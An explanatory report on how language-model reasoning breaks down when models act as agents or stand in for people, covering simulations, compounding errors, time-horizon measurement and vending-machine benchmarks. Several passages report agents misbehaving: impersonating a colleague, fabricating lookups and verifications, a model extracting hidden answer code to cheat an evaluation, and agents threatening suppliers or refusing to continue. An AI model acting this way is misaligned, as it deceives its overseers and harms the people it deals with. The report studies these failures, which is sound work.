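# How the reasoning of large language models fails when they act as agents in social systems

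## Language models as agents and as stand-ins for people

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers now connect these models to tools and let them work through tasks step by step. Models used this way are usually called agents. They write software, search the web, buy things and negotiate. Researchers also have language models play people, firms or states in simulated towns, markets and crises to study what happens to the group. Both uses place the model in a social system, where the result of a choice depends on what others choose. Models make reasoning errors there that tests of knowledge or mathematics do not reveal.

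### From predicting text to acting

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and a modern model is trained on trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Training adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

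None of this yet does anything in the world. For that the model needs a second program around it, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. Take an agent that must keep a bakery in stock. The harness shows the model the stock list (observation), and the model writes that the flour will run out on Thursday (reasoning) and that it wants to order two sacks (action). The harness passes the order to the supplier's website, which is one of the agent's tools, and puts the reply, perhaps that the supplier has none left, into the next prompt (result). Then the loop starts again. In symbols, at step t the model receives a history

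h_t = (o_1, r_1, a_1, …, o_t)

of observations o, reasoning r and actions a, and writes r_t and a_t. The world changes, and the harness collects o_(t+1). The full sequence is the agent's trajectory, and the number of steps over which it must keep acting correctly is its horizon.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything it should take into account has to be in the prompt, and the prompt has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A model may also use a long window badly. An agent that works for more than a short while therefore needs memory stored outside the model and a way to choose what to retrieve from it.

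### A day in a simulated town

The best-known early design for such a memory comes from 2023. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a small town called Smallville with 25 simulated residents and used GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, to write what each of them did. Every resident began as one paragraph of description. John Lin's gives him a pharmacy, a wife, Mei, who teaches at a college, a son, Eddy, who studies music theory, and opinions about the neighbours. The program cut the paragraph at its semicolons and stored the pieces as John's first memories. (That John "wakes" or "remembers" is shorthand for text from the model, which the game engine turned into movement.)

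The harness has the model plan John's day in advance, because a model that has to say only what a resident should do right now will pick something plausible for the moment and then pick it again. Without planning, the student Klaus Mueller would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and at one. The model first outlines the day in five to eight broad steps, then splits these into hours, and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes.

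At seven John gets up, washes, eats breakfast and checks the news. At eight Eddy gets up for his classes and mentions a composition due that week. Everything John perceives becomes a record in his memory stream, a list in which each entry holds a sentence of plain English, the time of its creation and the time of its last use. Soon afterwards Mei asks whether Eddy has left. The whole list would not fit into a prompt, so the harness scores every record:

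score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each record's recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the record was last retrieved. Before rescaling, it falls to 0.89 of its value after a day and 0.43 after a week. The model rates importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the record is made. Tidying a room gets 2, for example, and asking someone out on a date gets 8. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, one representing the meaning of the record and the other the meaning of the present situation. The program puts as many of the top records into the prompt as will fit. John's talk with Eddy is recent and relevant, and he tells Mei about the composition.

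In Park and colleagues' simulation, the harness prompts the model to reflect whenever the importance scores of an agent's recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the latest 100 records and asks which three questions it could best answer from them. It then retrieves records for each question and asks the model to draw general conclusions, citing records as evidence. For example, an agent named Klaus chooses to spend an hour with Maria, who shares his interest in research, whereas without reflections he would choose the dormitory neighbour he passes most often.

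John's plan can also change. At 4:56 one afternoon, John is home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The harness retrieves John's memories of Eddy, including that Eddy likes to walk when he thinks about music, and prompts the model to decide whether John should react. John asks Eddy how his composition is going. The harness rewrites John's plan from that minute on and adds the question to Eddy's memory as an event he may respond to.

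The researchers planted news of a Valentine's Day party in one simulated resident. Over two game days it reached twelve others, five of whom came. In interviews, three of the seven absentees cited other commitments, while the other four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. Residents also walked into shops after closing time, and one mistook her neighbour Adam Smith for the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Still, when 100 human judges ranked the residents' interview answers by believability, the full system scored 29.89 on a chess-style rating scale, against 22.95 for answers that crowdworkers had written in character and 21.21 for a version with no memory, planning or reflection. Believable answers may still differ from what real people would say, and because the residents were fictional, there were no real people's answers to compare theirs with.

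### Two uses and two standards of success

The bakery's agent acts for someone and should decide well. John Lin is a simulated decision-maker who stands in for a person and should decide as that person would, mistakes included. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) calls a model that acts for someone a solver and a model that stands in for someone a sampler. The second term fits because a stand-in should draw its behaviour from the range of things people plausibly do, which includes conceding late and settling for a poor deal.

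A guessing game shows that a model can play well against people yet imitate them poorly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reasoned without limit and expected the same of the others, they would choose 0 or a number next to it. Real players choose higher numbers. Students in a classic 1995 experiment averaged 36.73, which puts the winning number at about 24.5. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play the same game fifty times, telling it that it belonged to the group of students and had their skills and knowledge. Its answers averaged 22.01. A guess of 22 would do well against those students, but the model's average was almost 15 points below theirs, and an economist who relied on its answers would conclude that students think further ahead than they do. Llama 4 Maverick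 failed by both standards. Its average of 2.80 was close to the theoretical solution but far from both the winning number and the students' average.

A single answer of 22 would not show that a model is a poor stand-in for people, since some students presumably chose similar numbers. A stand-in should be judged by the spread of its answers over many runs. Frequent errors don't make it a good stand-in either, because they must be the kind of errors people make. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) separates human biases, such as weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, from distortions caused by the model's training, such as a habit of agreeing with the user. A simulation should reproduce the human biases without the training distortions.

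It is disputed whether better reasoning improves models both as agents and as stand-ins for people. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. The small model Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, switched to the gamble almost exactly where its average payoff overtook the sure sum, and it showed little of the human aversion to losses. This makes it a better adviser but a less accurate stand-in. By contrast, Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that extended reasoning moved models towards human-like ways of weighing evidence and turning belief into choice. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), reasoning models came closer both to people's estimates of what a game would pay and to the theoretical optimum, although GPT-5 was hard to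 steer into imitating a novice. These findings may be compatible. Where people are roughly right, a better reasoner comes closer to both their answers and the correct one, but where people err systematically, it cannot match both.

These experiments judge a model's answers without a long interaction between several agents. Andric tested a longer exchange, in which five agents bargain over a regulation for up to fifteen turns and an authority then decides whatever remains open. Of 315 runs in which the agents kept no structured notes, with models up to GPT-5.2, 314 ended without agreement, including all 135 with reasoning mode on. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on softened its position in 93% of its fifteen runs and took a different path each time, but every run ended the same way. When agents wrote short notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in a deal. The study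 had no human control group. Andric's standard is that no documented setting for human bargaining always ends the same way. The note-keeping agents also failed by that standard, because they compromised almost every time.

### The older kind of simulation

Social simulation, which uses a computer model of many interacting people to study the group, is much older than language models. Its traditional form is the agent-based model, in which the programmer writes behaviour as explicit rules, such as that a resident leaves a flooded district once two neighbours have left. These rules are crude, but anyone can read them, change the number of neighbours and run the model a thousand more times. With a language model, nobody has to write the rules, and the simulated people can talk. But the reasons for their choices are opaque, identical inputs can produce different responses, and the simulation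 costs more (Smallville's two days cost thousands of dollars). The ultimatum game illustrates what language models add. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder would take any positive amount, yet people often refuse less than 20 to 30% of the pot, according to *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*. The simulated people in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) offered 41 out of 100 on average and often rejected low offers. The paper's claim that rule-based models cannot produce this behaviour is too strong, since a programmer can write a refusal threshold in one line. The language model did reject low offers without being given a threshold. But thousands of ultimatum experiments precede these models, and the result may come more from published accounts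 of the game than from any understanding of how people respond to unfairness.

### Strong models in a difficult setting

As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open conjectures. Most published experiments on social reasoning used weaker models, so the date and model matter when interpreting every result. Strength at mathematics also does not establish that a model reasons well in social systems, because a conjecture does not change while the model works on it and a proof checker can test each step immediately.

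In a social system, advice can change the situation it was meant for. Suppose that every player in the guessing game takes advice from the same good model and enters 22. The target, two-thirds of the average, is then 14.7, and anyone who enters 15 beats them all. Other players also adapt. When the students of 1995 saw the results of earlier rounds, their numbers fell towards zero, and an entry that would have won the first round was soon far too high. Information is unequal too. Each party in Andric's negotiations had a private brief with its own red lines, and Taillandier and colleagues report that models do much better when every agent knows everything than when some knowledge is private. Finally, feedback comes late. A negotiator that concedes on turn three learns only at the end whether the concession helped, and by then a dozen other moves could equally explain the outcome.

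### Poor reasoning and harmful goals

An agent can do damage without reasoning badly. Suppose a bakery's agent is told to keep costs down. If it orders cheap flour that will arrive after the shelves are empty, its reasoning has failed, because the order defeats the purpose it should serve. If it gets a low price by lying to the supplier about a rival offer, its reasoning may be sound, and the fault lies in the goal or in the missing limits on how to pursue it. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether better reasoning, with the same goal and information, would have led to a different action. The distinction matters for remedies because a more capable model is less likely to misjudge the delivery date but more likely to lie well. A model standing in for a person is judged by what that person would do instead of by a goal, so a simulated head of state who orders an attack has not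 failed if the real one would have ordered it.

Behaviour alone does not always show which of the two has occurred. Andric's negotiators may have held out because this was sensible, since the authority would settle any open issues without penalising anyone. But agreement was possible under the same rules, because simple hand-coded agents with textbook concession strategies reached it in most runs, as did the models once they kept notes. It is harder to say whether agreeing was also the better choice for each party, because the scenarios assign no numerical payoffs to the outcomes.

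## How small errors add up over many steps

If the bakery's agent places one order a day and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting through 90 days without a mistake is about 40%. Each order is another chance to make a mistake, even though the later orders are no harder than the first.

### Accuracy per step and length of task

Call the probability of getting one step right p. Assume that p is the same at every step, that the outcome of one step does not affect another, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Two steps in a row then succeed with probability p × p, and a task of n steps succeeds with probability

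p^n

To find the length that the agent completes with probability s, set p^n = s and take logarithms. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), an agent with p = 0.99 can manage about 69 steps, and an agent with p = 0.999 can manage about 693. When p is close to 1, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so reducing the error rate to a tenth allows a task ten times as long. But if the task has to succeed 99% of the time, the agent with p = 0.999 can manage only about ten steps.

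Pessimists and optimists have both used this formula. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". By contrast, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single questions but lets a model finish much longer tasks.

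### A long sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues argue that when a model gets the first moves of a long puzzle right and then fails, it may have had the right plan but made a mistake carrying it out. They are responding to some researchers who conclude from such failures that the model cannot reason. The experiment they published in September 2025 gives the model both the plan and the necessary knowledge, so that only the execution can fail.

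The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the prompt gives the model a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total that starts at zero, and report the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−30), the correct reports are 12 and then −18.

The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would have been 86%, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

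The fall in accuracy could be due to the growing length of the prompt or to the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they injected more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

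Larger models showed the same effect. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but got worse as more errors were injected. This is possibly because training rewards models for continuing a text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a list of wrong sums.

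Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct results instead of plausible continuations. The prompt also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked on each turn more or less afresh. Asking a model without this training to write out its reasoning did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

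With reasoning, models could also do longer sums within a single turn. At an accuracy of at least 80%, none of the models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could add more than six numbers. Among reasoning models, the limit was 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini's to one in about 540. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

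For models that do self-condition, showing only the most recent turns worked better than asking them to check their work, because it hid most of their old mistakes. When the prompt asked for a recheck of the total at each turn, the Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck itself. Removing older turns is safe for a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, but a negotiating agent that saw only the last five messages might not know what it had promised at the start.

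### Errors that come in clusters

Self-conditioning means that steps are not independent, because each error makes later ones more likely. But if an agent fixes a share r of its errors before they do harm, its error rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the task length it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. The ability to notice and fix mistakes may therefore help as much as a large gain in accuracy.

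Accuracy can also collapse all at once. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred model variants how many identical items a list contained. Each model counted reliably up to its own limit, then began to guess, often giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000 that were far from the correct count. Independent mistakes would have produced small errors that grew gradually as the list got longer.

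Extra reasoning helped little here, in contrast to the running sum. This is probably because the sum names every item, so a model can write out each addition, whereas a row of identical letters gives it no way to mark its place. Dai and Fan conclude that current models don't follow rules reliably in general, but counting is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and an agent with a code tool can count exactly. They also found that GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors while solving a reasoning or coding problem than while keeping a second count, which is more relevant to agents. An agent might therefore keep a tally correctly when tested on that skill alone but lose count while arguing with a supplier.

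### Where errors enter a run

In real tasks the first error is often a bad decision, and the later steps may be consistent with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

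Wang and colleagues had the model Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, and mark the earliest error that led to each failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Forty of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Twenty-five were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that no agent had performed, and ten were observations that an agent misread or dropped. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

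In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, but an agent acted on the contradiction in only seven of them. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error completely. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

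These figures rest on Claude's reading alone, with no comparison between human annotators. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents correct their errors and succeed. Some of the failures were also not failures of reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

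Claude judged that an independent check of the evidence the agents ignored would have addressed 74% of the errors, a fixed statement of the task and its limits 67%, and a fresh look at the environment before acting 43%. Nobody has rerun the agents with these measures in place. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

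### Returning to an earlier state

An agent restored to an earlier point is less likely to repeat its mistake if it knows what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that saves the agent's context and working files before every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note on what it learned. The harness restores the context and files to that point, adds the note to the prompt and lets the agent continue.

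In one case, GPT-5.4 mini ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. When the agent carried on, it never recreated the files exactly. When it started over, it recovered the files but lost the repairs it had already finished. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before the bad command, kept the repairs and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without rewinding and 87.8% with it. Success fell to 51.2% without the note. When the harness restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, which was lower than without rewinding.

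The harness can restore only files in the agent's workspace. It can't take back an offer that a supplier has read, and the supplier may have changed its price in response. The agent also relied on an outside program to report errors, and a negotiation seldom has such a program.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

Step counts are hard to compare across real tasks, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty actions into one of eighty. The evaluation nonprofit METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals do most of them first, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic)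 curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that predicted chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the agent's running time, since an agent often finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In a January revision, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, presumably for more recent models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not use its tasks to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities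 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

All of these numbers are rough. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay in the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR (2026) notes that timing people differently could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap* that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

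Cheating also makes time-horizon estimates more uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. Such runs are little evidence of weak reasoning, since finding a hidden answer may take considerable skill.

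METR's data are also evidence against independent errors. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many of the failures therefore come from particular tasks that the model cannot do, and retrying those rarely helps.

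A 50% chance of success is a low standard for an agent that works unsupervised. If success declined with task length as p^n does, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. This is only a rough estimate because failures cluster. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

It is also uncertain how far the measure applies to work that involves other people. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and automatically scored, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for the November update, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's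 standard for an employee, including the two strongest, which are named in the title.

### A million steps without an error

If every step is a little unreliable, engineers can try to correct each one before the next begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of making every move correctly is about 1 in 10^456.

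The system, MAKER, treats every move as a separate task. For each one, a new call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because the prompt contains no long history, the model doesn't see a series of earlier mistakes that it might continue.

MAKER then puts each move to a vote. It asks for the same move several times and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and swap every vote. The mirrored sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

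1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. The necessary lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the amount of computation stays manageable.

The calculation assumes that errors in the votes are independent. But the model had repeated trouble with some positions, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER therefore discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and asks the model again. About one in ten of the longer answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones. With these precautions, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, solved the entire puzzle without an error.

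Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely improved the running sum in their task. A plausible reason is that all the votes at a given turn were based on the same history, including its mistakes, whereas each vote in MAKER was based on only a single position.

### Social tasks without separate steps

Voting works on the puzzle because each position has one correct next move under the given strategy, the prompt contains everything needed to find it, and a program can check whether two answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and left finding good plans to future work. Many of the errors that Wang and colleagues traced were planning errors. When a model is more likely to be wrong than right, voting lowers its accuracy. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

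Some tasks in social systems divide into steps that can be checked separately. When an agent matches invoices to orders or applies a written eligibility rule to applicants, a second model call can check each case without information about the others. Bargaining is different because nobody can judge a concession without knowing the moves that follow it. An agent could draft an offer ten times and send the most common version, but agreement among the drafts would show only what the model tends to write. The agent cannot send all ten to the same supplier and see which works best. The same difficulty arises when an agent decides whether to trust a new partner or how to answer a threat in a crisis.

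A simulated decision has no single correct answer that voting could identify. Suppose that 70% of people would accept a certain offer and that a model reproduces this share exactly. If a program sampled the model repeatedly for each decision until one answer led by three votes, the simulated people would accept 93% of the time, and refusals would fall from 30% to 7%.

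## Losing track of the situation over weeks and months

The system that solved the million-step puzzle put the complete position of the disks into every prompt, so the model did not have to remember anything. No such description exists for a shop, because the information its manager needs is scattered across months of emails, deliveries, bank entries and promises. An agent that works from incomplete or outdated information can reason correctly and still order the wrong thing.

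### How an agent's picture of its world decays

Suppose that the bakery's agent orders six sacks of flour on Monday, for delivery on Thursday. By Wednesday a long exchange with an oven repairer has filled the context window, and the harness has cut the oldest text, including the order. The agent has now forgotten the order, in the sense that its prompt no longer contains it. The bakery aims to have ten sacks, and the right amount to buy is

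order = target − (in stock + on the way)

Suppose an agent has to keep ten sacks of flour in stock. It has four on the shelf and ordered six on Monday, so it needs to order 10 − (4 + 6) = 0 more. Without a record of Monday's order, the agent calculates 10 − 4 = 6 and buys the flour a second time. If it instead counts an order that nobody placed, it buys too little and the shelf ends up empty.

A harness can have the model summarise old text before cutting it, but the model writes the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. A summary such as "ordered flour from the usual supplier" leaves out both the quantity and the date. Storing everything outside the model avoids that loss, but the harness then has to find the right record. In Smallville's scoring formula, a record not retrieved for 30 days keeps less than 3% of its original recency score, and it reaches the prompt only if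 it scores well on importance or relevance. Each retrieval restores the recency score, so a rule that rarely applies ranks below records in daily use and is harder to find.

An agent can also mislead itself by recording a guess as a fact. If the supplier never confirmed the order and the agent writes "flour arrives Thursday" in its notes, it will read the note in later calls with no sign that the delivery was uncertain. Self-conditioning makes new errors more frequent, whereas here the agent may reason soundly at every later step but from a false premise.

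### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Early guesses can lead a model to wrong answers even when the conversation fits easily in the context window. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into several pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and each later message adds at most one fact. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

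The tasks were Python functions, database queries, commands to other programs, school arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of about twenty documents. Fifteen models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, attempted each instruction ten times in each format. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over a conversation, losing on average 39% of its score with the full instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97% to 44% on database queries. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their full-instruction score, so splitting the instruction did not by itself explain the drop. The rules favoured the conversations in one respect, because a conversation ended in success as soon as any attempt was correct.

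To see whether the models had lost the ability or only used it less dependably, Laban and colleagues calculated two numbers from the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction now differed by about 50 points. Most of the models could still do the task, but a run that took a wrong turn early seldom recovered. The models tended to give a complete answer too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on that answer even when new facts contradicted it. They also neglected messages from the middle of the conversation. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions. Splitting the instruction into just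 two pieces was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

In a translation task, where each message added two sentences to a document, the same two models' performance barely dropped. A new sentence rarely changes how the earlier ones should be translated, whereas the detail about melting snow changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. Running a business is more like the snowball problem, since a supplier's bankruptcy can overturn a plan that was sensible the day before.

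*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend, not to a lack of capability. A training experiment partly supports this view. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to give the same answers in a conversation as they gave when they saw all the information at once. The models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance without help from a stronger model, so they must already have had the skill. The same paper reports that even leading models still performed worse in conversation in May 2026. The size of this difference with real users is uncertain. Laban and colleagues think it is probably larger than in their experiments, because their conversations always supplied everything the model needed. But real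 users can also object as soon as a model assumes something false, which could make the difference smaller.

### A vending machine in early 2025

Running a small business takes much longer than these conversations, although each decision is easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the founders of the AI safety startup Andon Labs, tests nine models on running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. It also sets each product's reference price, base demand and price sensitivity, which a program uses to calculate daily sales, adjusting for weather, season and day of the week.

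A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens. The harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of the history. To keep track of anything older, the agent had a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries and a searchable store of texts. The score was the value of the agent's cash and stock at the end. Each model had five runs.

| Model | Mean final value | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
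|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

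In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the stock and average sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Most breakdowns began when the agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email and sent its helper to stock the machine. The goods came later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again.

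In its shortest run, Sonnet wrote to an executive team that did not exist. It also thought a run ended after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee continued and reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to carry on, it answered that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier with legal action, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Hundreds of messages after giving up on its business, it noticed the date on an old delivery email, had the machine restocked and made some sales.

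### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson did not think the models failed simply because they cope badly with long inputs. If that were the cause, the models should fail while the input is growing, but Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory was full and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In a further test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

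The correlation is weak evidence because it depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight is 0.81. That higher figure proves little too, because an agent that writes many messages per day both fills its memory and uses up its run in fewer days. More importantly, an agent begins to lose old text once its memory is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, as one would expect if lost text contributed to their failures. So the data are evidence against growing length as the whole explanation, but they reveal little about forgetting. The records of the runs are more informative. In the typical breakdown, the agent misinterpreted a recent email and then kept to its interpretation.

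### A full year, with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs later made the simulation harder. According to its *Vending-Bench 2*, a run now covers a year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or substitute other goods, deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The agent is scored only on its bank balance after a year. It has better tools for notes and reminders, but its context window is still small for a year's business. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, gives a limit of 69,000 tokens with automatic trimming.

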